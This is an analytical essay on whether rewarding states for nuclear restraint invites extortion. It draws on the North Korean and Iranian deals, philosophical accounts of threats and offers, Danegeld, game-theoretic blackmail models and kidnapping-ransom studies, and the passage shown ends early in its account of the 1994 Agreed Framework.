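# Does paying states to stop dangerous programs invite extortion?

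## What the objection says

A reward for restraint is money, fuel, trade, technology or relief from sanctions that one government gives another for stopping a dangerous program, or for not starting one. The best-known cases concern nuclear weapons. In 1994 the United States promised North Korea fuel oil and two power reactors in return for a freeze on its plutonium production. In 2015 the United States and five other powers agreed to lift sanctions on Iran in return for limits on its uranium enrichment. Critics of both deals said that rewarding a government for ending a threat encourages it to threaten again, and encourages other governments to build threats of their own. They called this extortion, which here means creating or raising a threat in order to be rewarded for dropping it.

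Some defenders of such payments accept much of the objection. A supporter of the 1994 agreement, writing in Time, granted that President Bill Clinton was rewarding bad behavior and setting a bad precedent, but backed the deal anyway. Without it, the writer expected North Korea to build up its bomb-grade plutonium and perhaps set off a regional arms race. On that view, encouraging extortion is a harm to weigh against a worse alternative, so the size of the harm matters.

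### Fissile material, the treaty and the inspectors

A bomb needs fissile material, meaning plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and producing it is the hardest step for a state building its first weapon. To make plutonium, a state runs uranium fuel through a reactor, where neutrons turn part of the uranium into plutonium, and then chemically separates the plutonium from the spent fuel. To enrich uranium, it spins uranium gas in centrifuges to raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the fuel for most power reactors is 3 to 5 percent, and weapon designers want about 90 percent. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, and reaching 5 percent takes more than half the work of reaching 90. A state that could build a weapon but has not done so has what specialists call nuclear latency.

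Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, the five states that tested nuclear weapons before 1967 may keep them. Every other member promises never to acquire any, but may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. A member may leave on three months' notice if it judges that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is linked to the United Nations, checks that members without nuclear weapons keep their promise. Its inspectors measure stocks of nuclear material, fit seals and cameras, and compare what they find with what the state has declared. They can report a breach, which may then go to the UN Security Council, but they cannot punish one. If a payer wants confirmation of a result, such as a sealed reactor, before it hands over the reward, it usually relies on these inspectors.

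Under these rules, a member can enrich uranium for power stations, come within months of having a bomb and then give notice that it is leaving, and it can plausibly cite the treaty in its favor at each step.

### The child who kicks

In September 2008, while North Korea was threatening to restart its reactor at Yongbyon, the American journalist Claudia Rosett illustrated the objection in PJ Media's *The North Korean Nuclear Payola*. She imagined a schoolchild who kicks his classmates and a teacher who scolds him gently and gives him a sweet. Whatever the teacher intended, Rosett wrote, the other children will now try kicking too. She also compared this to a market, where existing suppliers make more of a product and new suppliers enter when buyers pay more for it. Her example was the American government's implicit guarantee for risky home loans, which she said produced a boom in risky lending.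 Economists use the term moral hazard for the general problem, in which a payment meant to reduce a harm gives people a reason to cause it.

The problem arises because the danger comes from someone who makes choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* points out that a coercer, unlike a storm, responds to how readily people give in. If would-be victims yield easily, making threats becomes more rewarding.

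Rosett's market comparison contains three claims, any of which could be true while the others are false. The first is that a state that has been paid will threaten again to collect again. The second is that other states will see the payment and build a threat of their own to sell. Rosett's classroom illustrates this second claim, and critics press it hardest. John Bolton, a former American ambassador to the United Nations, told The Washington Times (2007) that a new deal with North Korea sent a bad signal to Iran, because would-be proliferators would learn that holding out brings a reward. The third claim is that the price rises. Rosett held that higher pay-offs give other regimes a stronger incentive to try. Each settlement may also become the minimum for the next.

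The objection is stronger than the market comparison suggests. In an ordinary market, new sellers push the price down. But a government that buys restraint from one state gets no protection from another, so the sellers do not compete, and the government may have to pay each of them full price.

The classroom comparison errs in the other direction. A child loses nothing by kicking, while a state that builds a weapons program spends years and a great deal of money on it and risks sanctions or attack. Rosett allowed for this. Penalties are supposed to cancel out the rewards, she wrote, and when Libya gave up its nuclear equipment in 2003, the penalty in view was the fate of Saddam Hussein, whom an American-led invasion had just overthrown. She complained that the penalties had since weakened. The careful form of the objection is therefore about net gain, which is what the state collects minus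 what it loses through the program and the punishment. If a state collects a reward but still ends up worse off than it would have been without the program, other states have no reason to copy it.

### Threats, offers and the baseline

"Extortion" implies a threat, but the deals, as written, look like ordinary bargains. Philosophers have worked on the distinction between threats and bargains since Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nozick held that one party coerces another when it tries to stop the other from doing something, announces a consequence that would make doing it less attractive, is believable, and succeeds at least partly because the other wants to avoid that consequence. When a state sells restraint, the action it wants to prevent is the other government's refusal to pay.

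That definition covers both a robber and a salesman, since each says what will happen if the other person declines. Telling them apart requires a baseline, the course of events against which to measure the proposal. A threat worsens the recipient's position relative to the baseline, and an offer does not. A passer-by who keeps her wallet normally comes to no harm, so the robber's terms make refusal worse than normal. A customer who declines a holiday package is where she would have been anyway.

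The philosopher Hillel Steiner put this as a ranking, which *Coercive Offers* reproduces. Let *a* be how good things are for the recipient if she complies, *b* how good they are if she refuses, and *n* how good they would have been had no one made the proposal. Then

- an offer has *a* > *b* = *n*;
- a threat has *n* > *a* > *b*;
- a "throffer", a mixture of the two, has *a* > *n* > *b*.

The scheme fails for offers that nobody wants, where *b* exceeds *a*, but it fits the nuclear cases well. Suppose a government puts the harm from a neighbor's weapons program at 10 and the cost of buying it out at 3. Complying is then worth −3 and refusing is worth −10. If the neighbor would have run the program anyway, *n* is also −10, and the payment is an offer that saves the buyer 7. If the neighbor has the program only because it hoped to sell it, *n* is 0, and the same payment is a loss of 3 under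 threat. The reactor, price and contract are the same in both cases, which differ only in *n*, the value of something that did not happen.

There is also more than one way to fill in *n*. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every morning and one day promises to skip the beating if the slave does some task. The promise is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, since no one should beat him at all. In *Coercion*, Kiener calls these two standards the statistical and the moral baseline.

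Critics of nuclear deals tend to start from what a state owes, while defenders start from what it would do without a deal. The Jerusalem Post's *North Korea's deal* objected to rewarding a regime for stopping what it should never have been doing. That objection uses the moral baseline, under which an NPT member owes the world its restraint for nothing. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, defending the 1994 agreement, argued that North Korea would almost certainly have a larger and more dangerous program without it. This prediction can be right even if the newspaper is right about what North Korea owed.

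Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient prefers. A paying government prefers a world in which the other state kept its promises, so under his rule most of these deals are responses to threats. But preference alone is a poor guide. Michael Gorr let the recipient's preferences settle every case, so he had to accept that if Jones dislikes Smith's television watching and Smith proposes to stop for a fee, Smith coerces Jones. The encyclopedia records this odd result in its *Notes to Coercion*.

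Blackmail complicates the moral baseline further. Kiener gives the case of someone who threatens to report a person's crimes unless that person joins a clinical trial. Reporting the crimes is legitimate, but using the threat of it to make the person join is wrong. A state that threatens to leave the NPT unless others pay is in much the same position, since the treaty gives it the right to leave.

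### A program built to sell

Nozick returned to the subject in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (Nozick, 1974), with an example that bears on the critics' charge. Your neighbor plans to put up a hideous structure on his own land. If he really wants it, paying him to drop the plan is what Nozick called a productive exchange, because you avoid a structure he would otherwise have built. Now suppose he has no wish to build and made the plan only so that you would pay him to abandon it. Your payment buys relief from a danger that would not exist if such payments were impossible. Blackmail works the same way. The victim values the blackmailer's silence, but would be no worse off if everyone knew that silence could not be bought.

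The test also applies to reactors. Some states would have a nuclear program even if no government ever paid for nuclear restraint and every government knew it, because they want electricity or fear invasion. Paying such a state to stop removes a real danger and may be worth the money. If a state would not have the program without the prospect of payment, then other governments' willingness to pay created the danger.

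This version also makes the comparison at the right time. Steiner's *n* describes what happens if no one makes the proposal, once the reactor is already built. A state that built it only to sell its closure may well run it if nobody pays, so its terms look like a genuine offer during the talks. But states that might imitate it are still deciding whether to build at all, so the comparison has to begin before construction starts.

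Nozick also argued that a seller of silence may fairly charge only for what he gives up by staying silent. An author who finds a damaging secret while researching a book may ask only for the royalties lost by leaving it out. By that standard, a state that closes a power reactor could claim the value of the lost electricity. Fuel oil fits this principle, but diplomatic recognition and security guarantees are harder to fit. Nozick added that a writer who simply enjoys revealing secrets may charge differently, but a racketeer who enjoys violence may not, because what he threatens is already morally forbidden. A state that sincerely wants a bomb after promising not to build one resembles the racketeer. It has no fair claim to payment, but buying it out could still be a good bargain, since its program would exist even if no one offered to pay. The phrase "rewarding bad behavior" does not distinguish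 what a state deserves from what a payment will encourage.

### Lifting a penalty

Much of what critics count as payment is the lifting of penalties. Rosett's main example of a profitable surrender was Libya, which had its sanctions lifted, came off the American list of terrorist sponsors and won a seat on the UN Security Council. In Forbes' *Nuclear Fiascoes* (2015), she described sanctions relief for Iran as far more lucrative than the aid North Korea had received, and cited estimates that it would free at least $55 billion of Iranian money frozen abroad.

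The relief is an enormous gain for Iran compared with its position the day before the deal, but not with its position before the program began. Iran gets back its own money and its old customers, after losing years of revenue and paying for the centrifuges. A state deciding whether to copy Iran has not yet borne those losses, so it would weigh them against the relief. If relief only undoes penalties that the program brought on, the imitator ends up worse off than if it had never started.

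The defenders' accounting works only within that limit. Much of Libya's punishment was for terrorism, so it could come out ahead by trading nuclear equipment for an end to that punishment. Relief also comes at once, while the equipment may remain. Rosett objected that Iran kept its enrichment plants. A freeze leaves the machinery intact, so the state can threaten to restart it, whereas dismantlement destroys or removes the machinery. Her other worry, that the money would strengthen a hostile government, is serious, but it would apply equally to a state that had never considered extortion.

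### What would count as evidence

Evidence for the repeat demand would be a state that received what the deal promised, restarted its program or threatened to, and then asked for another reward to stop again. The Heritage Foundation's *North Korea Nuclear Weapons Agreement Falls Short* saw this in the 2007 deal, in which, it argued, North Korea gained benefits for returning to the earlier state of affairs. The claim is weaker if the state restarted its program after the payer defaulted. An analysis in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists described the promised reactors as more a signal of American commitment than a bribe, and the chronic construction delays as a signal that the commitment was missing. If so, North Korea might have returned to its own reactor in response to a broken bargain.

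Secret cheating is weaker evidence of extortion than it first appears. Rosett accused North Korea of both nuclear extortion and secretly pursuing uranium enrichment while taking aid. But nobody pays to stop a program they don't know about, so a hidden plant suggests that the state wanted the weapon, or at least the option of building one. The cheating shows that the payer got less than it paid for, but not that the payment caused the program.

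The dates of programs and payments are the most important evidence on whether paying one state leads others to imitate it. The claim gains support if states with no earlier nuclear effort start one after a visible payment, let others see it, and soon ask to be paid to stop. It loses support if the program began before the payment, or if the state has an obvious military reason for a bomb and turns down generous terms. Few states have ever tried to build nuclear weapons, so even a complete record would give a small sample, and states that considered a program and dropped the idea seldom announce it.

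Only a comparison of similar deals can show that the price is rising. A later deal may cost more because it buys dismantlement rather than a freeze, or because the state has since tested a bomb and has more to sell. A higher price is also not a threat in itself. *Coercion* (2026), an ethics course handout, explains Harry Frankfurt's point against Nozick that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before but is only making a poorer offer. The sign of extortion would be a state raising the danger in order to raise the price. This is one use of brinkmanship, which means deliberately risking disaster to make the other side give way.

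All of these tests depend on the baseline, and governments have reasons to disguise it. Nozick's condition that a threat must be believable means that a state building a program to sell has to build real reactors and appear reluctant to give them up. A state that intends to keep its bomb can gain time and sanctions relief by seeming willing to sell, so the two can look alike for years. Many governments probably fit neither description. The Bulletin analysis calls nuclear capability North Korea's main source of bargaining leverage, and a program that provides leverage may also deter an invasion and please the army.

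People who agree on what happened after the 1994 deal with North Korea can still disagree about what would have happened without it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation compares the deal with a North Korea that went on making plutonium, and by that comparison the payment bought almost a decade of restraint. Rosett compares it with a regime that had lost its Soviet subsidies and its founder and was "on the ropes" until the deal helped to rescue it. By her comparison, the payment helped the government that later built the bombs to survive.

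## Tribute, ransom and the theory of repeated payment

### England's payments to the Vikings

Between 991 and 1018 England made seven large payments to Viking armies. The sums rose, one leader came back after taking the money, and new armies arrived. These events seem to match all three parts of Rosett's market objection, though the details are messier.

Vikings resumed raiding the English coast in about 980, after decades of peace in which, according to Aspects of History's *Can Aethelred the Unready Be Rehabilitated?*, England had grown rich and let its military decline. In 991 a fleet defeated the men of Essex at Maldon and killed their commander, Ealdorman Byrhtnoth. On the advice of his nobles, King Æthelred paid the raiders 10,000 pounds of silver. The Anglo-Saxon Chronicle, a set of annals kept by English monks, gives the sums paid later, but its manuscripts disagree about some of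 them, and historians dispute whether the largest should be taken literally.

| Year | Pounds of silver | Recipients | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 991 | 10,000 | The fleet that won at Maldon | Raids continued |
| 994 | 16,000 | Olaf Tryggvason and Swein Forkbeard | Olaf never attacked again; Swein returned in 1003 |
| 1002 | 24,000 | A fleet that had raided since 997 | A truce, then Æthelred's massacre of Danes in England |
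| 1007 | 36,000 | The fleet that arrived in 1006 | Two years without a major attack |
| 1012 | 48,000 | Thorkell the Tall's army | Thorkell entered Æthelred's service with 45 ships |
| 1014 | 21,000 | The army at Greenwich, then serving Æthelred | Cnut invaded the next year |
| 1018 | 72,000, plus 10,500 from London | The army of Cnut, by then king of England | Cnut sent most of his fleet home |

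Rudyard Kipling's poem "Dane-geld" (1911), in which he warned that whoever pays the Dane never gets rid of him, made these payments a byword for the folly of buying off a threat. But some of the raiders England paid did stop attacking it. Olaf Tryggvason was confirmed as a Christian with Æthelred as his sponsor, swore not to return as an enemy, kept his word and became king of Norway. Thorkell changed sides and helped to hold London against Swein in 1013.

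Swein Forkbeard, king of Denmark, fits Kipling's lesson best. He took English silver in 994, came back in 1003 and had conquered the country by the end of 1013. But his first return came after Æthelred ordered the killing of Danes living in England, in November 1002, so revenge may have motivated it as much as the earlier payment did.

The evidence for imitation is the arrival of new armies. Thorkell, who arrived in 1009, had no known part in the earlier payments, and the Chronicle names no leader for the fleet of 1006. A runestone at Yttergärde in Sweden records that a man named Ulf took three payments in England, from Tosti, then Thorkell, then Cnut. Æthelred could pay off a leader, but the crews were free to join the next one.

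The rise in payments is harder to interpret. The figure for 1012 is almost five times that for 991, but the later armies were larger, and part of the money paid in 1014 was wages. The payment of 1018 bought no peace, since Cnut had already won and was taxing his new subjects to pay off his own men. The silver did not create the threat either, because the raids came first and a fleet that received nothing could still plunder a rich and poorly defended coast.

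England also had a chance to use the time it bought. Æthelred fought as well as paid, and Rounded Globe's *England's Unlikely Commander* argues that historians have neglected his many campaigns. After the payment of 1007, he ordered the whole country to build warships. In 1009 two of his commanders quarreled, one of them burned some 80 ships that a storm had driven ashore, and Thorkell landed that summer. *Did Ethelred the Unready make optimal choices when paying Danegeld* (2026), a paper in *Rationality and Society*, uses game theory to judge his dealings with Swein instead of relying on the usual verdict that he was weak.

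### One payment or many

*Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) studies a threatener that can carry out its threat only once and cannot bind itself to do so if the victim refuses to pay, or to drop the threat if the victim pays. Shavell and Spier illustrate this with Viking history, where nobody could enforce a Viking's promise to stay away.

The outcome then depends on whether carrying out the threat would help or hurt the threatener. If it would hurt, the victim can safely refuse to pay, because the threatener would harm itself by following through. Shavell and Spier found that if it would help, a single payment fails, because the threatener can take the money and carry out the threat anyway. An endless stream of payments can work, since the threatener then has future income to lose.

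Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, applied this reasoning to war. In their model, a potential aggressor decides at every moment whether to attack, a weaker country decides how much to pay, and war ends the game. They looked for outcomes in which the aggressor would want to carry out every threat when the time came.

Suppose that war would bring the aggressor a gain worth 10 and cost the victim 50. Both sides would be happy with a single payment of 30 in exchange for peace. But once the aggressor has the 30, war is still worth another 10, so it attacks. Now suppose that the victim pays *b* every year instead, with no end date. If money a year from now is worth 5 percent less than money today (a discount rate *r* of 0.05), the stream is worth *b*/*r*. The aggressor keeps the peace while this is at least its gain from war, and the victim is willing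 to pay while it is at most its loss:

10 ≤ *b*/0.05 ≤ 50, so *b* lies between 0.5 and 2.5 a year.

A stream of 1.5 a year is worth the same as the failed payment of 30, but the aggressor always has payments worth 30 still to come and would lose them by attacking.

Schwarz and Sonin add a second condition, that the victim must believe cutting the payments would lead to war. Otherwise it will keep its money. A stream of payments therefore keeps the peace only while the threat remains credible, and the arrangement constrains the payer as well as the recipient.

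The arrangement fails if the payments have a known end date. When eight payments of 1.5 are left, they are worth about 9.7 in total, less than the 10 from war, so the aggressor will attack. The victim can foresee this and has no reason to make the payment just before the attack, so the aggressor has no reason to wait for it. The same reasoning applies to each earlier payment, back to the first year. The University of Helsinki lecture slides *Schelling on bargaining* (2005) set out this backward argument for any fixed number of periods. Real governments seldom reason so far ahead, but they do notice when a deal's benefits are about to end and the other side's equipment is still in place.

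The models differ on where in the range the price settles. Schwarz and Sonin put it at the bottom, 0.5 a year in the example. Suppose the victim has been paying 2 a year and trims the rate to 1.9. Attacking would mean giving up 1.9 a year for a war worth 0.5 a year, so the aggressor accepts the cut, and the victim can trim again. That result depends on their assumption that payments change gradually. In the Helsinki version, the victim chooses a fresh payment each period, and any price in the range can last, because one underpayment may convince the threatener that no more money is coming.

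A lump sum can succeed if it changes what the threatener could gain. Schwarz and Sonin mention a legend that the Romans gave Attila the Hun all their gold, which left him less reason to sack the city. Dismantlement can have the same effect in a nuclear deal, because it leaves a state little to threaten with until it rebuilds. But the state also loses the means to make the payer keep its side of the deal, so it will want the money first, while the payer will want the dismantlement first. A freeze avoids that standoff, but the threat remains and the payer must keep paying to hold it off.

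### Payments that strengthen the recipient

So far the payments have not affected the threat. But tribute can pay for more ships, which the recipient can then use to demand more tribute.

Schwarz and Sonin show that payments that strengthen the aggressor do not always lead to war. In one of their examples, war would bring the aggressor 1 a year if it had received nothing, and up to 2 a year as the payments made it stronger. The victim can start with low payments because the aggressor expects larger ones later. The payments then rise toward about 1.62 a year and level off there, because at that point the aggressor collects as much as war would bring.

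In another example, the payments have no ceiling. Each extra unit of annual payment adds a full unit to what the aggressor would win in a war, and both sides are risk-averse, so each further loss hurts more than the last. To keep the aggressor content, the victim has to raise its annual payment by about 0.64 units every year, forever. It does better to fight at once, before its payments have strengthened the aggressor's army. Schwarz and Sonin interpret the concessions to Hitler in the 1930s this way. They use the same reasoning to explain why Nicholas II of Russia and Louis XVI of France refused to share power, arguing that each feared any concession would help the opposition demand another.

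The form of a payment matters as much as the amount. Fuel for power stations adds little to an army's strength, while unrestricted cash can buy missiles. Rosett complains that sanctions relief would strengthen a hostile Iranian government, which would be a reason to expect higher demands later.

### How small risks make a bluff believable

Shavell and Spier found that a victim can refuse to pay if attacking would also harm the attacker. Schwarz and Sonin's main result is that a blackmailer can get around this through brinkmanship, by threatening to do something that might start a war instead of threatening war itself.

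Suppose that war would cost the blackmailer 20 and the victim 50. The blackmailer demands 2 a year, which is worth 40 at a discount rate of 5 percent, and it can take a step that leads to war one time in ten. If the victim skips a payment and the blackmailer does nothing, the victim concludes that it can stop paying for good. Taking the step gives the blackmailer a 10 percent chance of losing 20 and a 90 percent chance of restoring the payments, worth 40. That is an average gain of 34, so the step is worth taking.

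The victim can make the same calculation. Skipping one month's payment saves it about 0.17, but the blackmailer's response carries a one-in-ten chance of replacing payments worth 40 with a war that costs 50, an expected loss of 1. So the victim pays, although neither side wants a war. This works only if the blackmailer responds quickly. If it reacted only once a year, the victim would save 2 each time for the same risk, and skipping would be worthwhile.

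Schwarz and Sonin illustrate the point with the Chevalier d'Eon, a French diplomat in London under Louis XV who fell out with his ambassador. D'Eon held secret letters about the king's preparations to invade Britain. Publishing them would have made him a hated traitor in both countries, so the French court ignored his demands. He then published a pamphlet with small extracts and vague hints that more existed. Each hint raised the chance that the English would look for the rest. The king gave him an allowance and let him stay in England.

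Schwarz and Sonin conclude that a nuclear bomb is a poor instrument of blackmail, because its owner can either use it or not, whereas an air force can do harm in any amount. But a government that is still building a bomb can break a seal, send an inspector home, restart a reactor or test a missile, and each step makes war a little more likely without starting one. By this reasoning, a state may have more bargaining power while it is building a weapon than after finishing it.

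The same model also has an outcome in which the victim never pays and the blackmailer never takes a risky step. Which outcome occurs depends on what each side expects of the other. In another outcome, the victim cuts its payment from time to time, the blackmailer responds with a risky step, and payments resume. Schwarz and Sonin suggest that the Irish Republican Army's bombings and Britain's slow concessions may have followed that pattern.

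The victim fares better in a more recent model. In *Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information and Risk Preference*, Hwang (2025) assumes that the threatener does not know how much the victim can bear. The threatener makes an offer in every round, and a rejection hurts both sides. A weak victim that accepts a harsh offer reveals its weakness and gets harsh offers from then on. It will therefore reject the first one unless the terms make up for all the harsh offers to follow, and such terms are seldom worthwhile for the threatener. Hwang concludes that brinkmanship usually fails, and cites North Korea, which uses it often but remains one of the most isolated countries in the world.

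Hwang also found that the threatened party can defend itself by announcing a precondition and refusing to consider any offer that falls short of it. This helps if the threatener is likely to have something acceptable to offer. Governments do this when they insist on a halt to testing before they will talk.

### Building a threat in order to sell it

All these models begin with a threat that already exists, whereas an imitator is still deciding whether to build one. A simple inequality, with invented numbers, shows what that decision depends on. Let *q* be the chance that someone pays, *R* the reward, *c* the cost of building the program, and *P* the punishment if nobody pays. Building in order to sell is worthwhile if

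*qR* − *c* − (1 − *q*)*P* > 0.

With *R* = 5, *c* = 3 and *P* = 4, the state expects to lose 2.5 if it thinks it has an even chance of a buyer and to gain 1.1 if it puts the chance at 90 percent. It breaks even at about 78 percent.

Critics of nuclear deals in effect argue that each payment raises other governments' estimates of *q*. That is plausible, but the inequality shows that a payment can make extortion more attractive without leading another state to attempt it. If a visible deal raises another state's estimate from 50 to 70 percent, that state still expects to lose 0.7 and does not try. It also has to believe that it would get the same treatment. A small country far from any American ally may reasonably doubt that a payment to North Korea is good evidence of its own chances.

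Punishment deters less once payment becomes likely. At *q* = 0.9 the state has only a 10 percent chance of being punished, and *P* would have to rise from 4 to 15 to remove the profit. Adding 1.1 to the cost of building, *c*, would have the same effect, because every builder bears that cost, including those that are later paid to stop. Sanctions that start early and are never refunded are part of *c*. The years of oil revenue that Iran lost and did not recover should therefore deter a would-be imitator more than threats of what will happen if talks fail.

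The inequality leaves out any value the weapon itself has for the state. A state that wants a bomb to deter an invasion may build one even if *q* is zero, and by Nozick's test, paying it did not create the danger.

Checking results before paying stops a state from collecting the reward while keeping its program, provided that the inspection is honest and the inspectors can find what the state has hidden. It does not stop a state from building a program only to sell it. Such a state wants the inspectors to see the reactor, and later to see that the reactor has gone. Verification may even help it, because a government is more willing to buy what it can confirm, which raises *q*. Chemical plants have exploited carbon credits in this way, by producing more of a waste gas so that they could earn credits for destroying it.

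A payer could try to close this gap with a cut-off date, rewarding only programs that existed before it announced the reward. This would formally exclude imitators, but a new reactor is just as dangerous as an old one. When a state that missed the date comes close to building a bomb, the payer will have the same reasons to make a deal as before, and everyone can predict this.

### Refusing for the sake of reputation

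A government can lower *q* only by refusing deals that would cost less than the danger they remove. Economists have studied that choice through a puzzle about a chain store with branches in many towns, which threatens a price war against any competitor that opens in one of them. A price war costs the store more than sharing the market, so it has no reason to fight in the last town. Competitors know this, so fighting in the second-to-last town would not deter the last one, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town. The German economist Reinhard Selten showed in 1978 that the store should never fight, but he thought the result absurd.

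In 1982 the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that if competitors think there is even a small chance that the store enjoys fighting, an ordinary store gains by fighting early so that they mistake it for one that does. This is the formal case for never paying an extortionist. A single refusal may leave the victim worse off than paying, but it deters people who have not yet made their demands.

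The case for refusing to pay is strongest when one payer faces many possible extorters. The extorter has the advantage when it faces many victims, as in a protection racket, because punishing one shopkeeper who refuses keeps the others paying. The United States has only a few possible nuclear extorters to deter, and years pass between cases, so a reputation for refusing has fewer chances to make up for the losses of building it than the chain store's reputation does.

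The refusal also has to be believable. The Helsinki slides list ways a bargainer can bind itself, such as hiring an agent who earns a bonus only at a certain price, or promising a third party a large sum if the bargainer settles for less. A legislature that forbids payments does something similar, but its ban has the same problem as the cut-off date, because the legislature can repeal it in a crisis.

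In *Rational Appeasement* (2004), the political scientist Treisman argued that the chain-store reasoning leaves out exhaustion. Fighting the first challenger may prove a state's resolve but leave it too weak to fight the second. In his model, two challengers decide in turn whether to defy a central power, which may be strong or weak.

In a simple example, the stake in each dispute is 1.5 and fighting costs 1. The challengers think there is a 75 percent chance that the center is strong, in which case it wins the stake whenever it fights. If fighting does not reduce what the center can win later, even a weak center should fight the first challenger, because it loses 1 but scares the second into handing over 1.5. The result changes if one fight halves what a strong center can win in the next. A second fight would then bring 0.75 and cost 1, so the second challenger knows that no center will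 fight again and defies it. A strong center that fights the first challenger therefore ends up with 0.5. If it gives way instead, it keeps its strength and collects 1.5 from the second challenger, who can't take giving way as a sign of weakness because strong centers do it too.

Treisman offers two histories, which he says are illustrations rather than tests. Between 1895 and 1902 Britain gave way to the United States over Venezuela's border, a Central American canal and Alaska's border. France did not conclude that Britain was soft. When French and British forces met at Fashoda in Sudan in 1898, the Royal Navy mobilized and France backed down. Spain under Philip IV instead fought almost everywhere to protect its *reputación*. Its campaigns in Italy drained money from its army in the Netherlands, where funding fell from 39 million florins in 1621–25 to 29 million in 1626–30. The Dutch stepped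 up their attacks, captured the Spanish treasure fleet in 1628 and occupied part of Brazil in 1630.

Treisman also considered what would follow if the United States appeased a nuclear-armed North Korea. He allowed that this might send dangerous messages, but denied that it would show a lack of resolve against countries without nuclear weapons, because even a resolute state would be cautious with a nuclear opponent. This answers the charge of weakness well, but not the charge of moral hazard, because the challengers in his model exist from the start and have a fixed capacity to fight. A government that concludes Washington is careful with nuclear states has a reason to acquire nuclear weapons. His argument is most useful to a payer with several existing threats to manage, and it offers little guidance on how many new threats the payments will attract.

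### What kidnappers did

There are far more cases of kidnapping than of nuclear diplomacy, and governments have followed different policies on ransom for decades. In *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) sorted countries into three groups by how often they made concessions and tracked the number of kidnappings in each group over time. Their statistical model allows the underlying rate to shift at dates not chosen in advance. Between 2001 and 2013, successful negotiations by terrorists led to 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. From 1978 to 2013, the increase was 26 to 57 percent.

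Todd Sandler put the result more bluntly in Horner (2016), *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*, a press release from his university. He said that each hostage a government frees by giving in leads to about one more abduction. At that rate, a government that always pays will keep facing new ransom demands. Americans were still the most frequent victims, with 84 since 2001, and Sandler expected them to remain the leading target whatever their government did, but he said the number would have been much higher if Washington had paid.

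The think tank New America reached a different conclusion in *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017). Using its own database of 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates had seized since 2001, it found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage. The United States, which refuses to pay, had 225 hostages. Italy had 148, France 143 and Britain, which also refuses, 137. Instability in countries such as Iraq, Syria and Yemen explained the pattern better.

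Those totals don't account for how many citizens each country has within reach of kidnappers. Dividing by population, a crude correction, gives roughly 0.7 hostages per million people for the United States, 2.2 each for Britain and France, and 2.5 for Italy. The low American rate seems to support refusing to pay, but Britain also refuses and has the same rate as France, which has paid. A better correction would use the number of aid workers, journalists, engineers and sailors each country has in dangerous places, but nobody has a good count.

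Brandt and colleagues' design handles this problem better because it follows the same countries over time, so lasting differences between them matter less. But when an armed group grows stronger in a region, it will probably seize more people and also win more of its negotiations, so its success in negotiations may look like the cause of the extra kidnappings. Governments also hide their ransoms, so any list of concessions has gaps.

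New America's clearest finding is that jihadist groups freed 81 percent of their hostages from European Union countries other than Britain, but only 33 percent of the British and 25 percent of the Americans. If refusing to pay does deter kidnappers, most of the harm from refusing falls on the people already in captivity.

Brian Jenkins, who began studying hostage cases for the RAND Corporation in 1972, reviewed this research in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (2018). He judged the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping to be stronger than the evidence that refusing them deters it, but admitted that this judgment was tentative. Concessions could encourage kidnapping even if refusing them does not deter it, because a kidnapper who hears that Washington will not pay may still want publicity, a shield against bombing or money from the victim's employer.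 Similarly, a payment might encourage a nuclear program that a refusal would not have prevented, because the state also wanted the program for its own defense.

His account of Argentina in the 1970s shows all three of the critics' predictions coming true. The government refused to bargain with urban guerrillas, so the guerrillas turned to companies, which paid. Ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. When foreign firms withdrew their expatriate staff, the guerrillas seized local employees instead. Jenkins found that elsewhere, reports of huge ransoms drew in criminal gangs, some of which posed as terrorists to increase their leverage. The Reagan administration had a similar experience in the 1980s, when it secretly sold arms to Iran to win the release of Americans held in Lebanon. As some hostages came home, the groups there seized others, so they still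 had hostages to trade.

These rates do not carry over to nuclear programs. A kidnapping takes a few armed men and some planning, so *c* in the inequality is tiny. Jenkins notes that Argentine guerrillas could raise as much from one abduction as Uruguay's Tupamaros did from about 30 bank robberies. A plutonium program takes years, costs a great deal and is hard to hide from satellites, so far fewer governments can respond to a higher price.

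Jenkins found that what happened to the kidnappers mattered more than any ransom policy. American families routinely pay ransoms in domestic cases, often with help from the FBI, yet kidnapping for ransom is uncommon in the United States because the police usually catch the kidnappers and the courts punish them severely. A family can pay and the kidnapper can still be punished, because the family's promise does not bind the police. A government that pays another state for restraint can rarely also punish it, because the other state will usually insist on an end to punishment as part of the deal.

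## The 1994 Agreed Framework with North Korea

On 2 June 1994 President Clinton announced that he would ask the UN Security Council for sanctions on North Korea. On 21 October his negotiators signed the Agreed Framework, which promised North Korea two nuclear power reactors and a yearly supply of fuel oil. The charge of extortion rests largely on how the United States moved from seeking sanctions to promising aid.

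### How North Korea gained its leverage

North Korea's nuclear program began long before any American offered to pay for its closure. According to a 1997 Hoover Institution essay by Victor Gilinsky, a former member of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, North Korea had run a 5-megawatt reactor at Yongbyon since 1986. It started building a 50-megawatt reactor in 1984 and a 200-megawatt one in 1989. Officials label the reactors by these nominal electrical outputs, but Gilinsky thought they looked more like plutonium producers than power stations.

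An earlier bargain also contributed to the crisis. In about 1985 the Soviet Union agreed to supply about 2,000 megawatts of power reactors, apparently on condition that North Korea join the NPT. North Korea joined, legally committing itself not to acquire nuclear weapons, but the Soviet Union collapsed without delivering the reactors.

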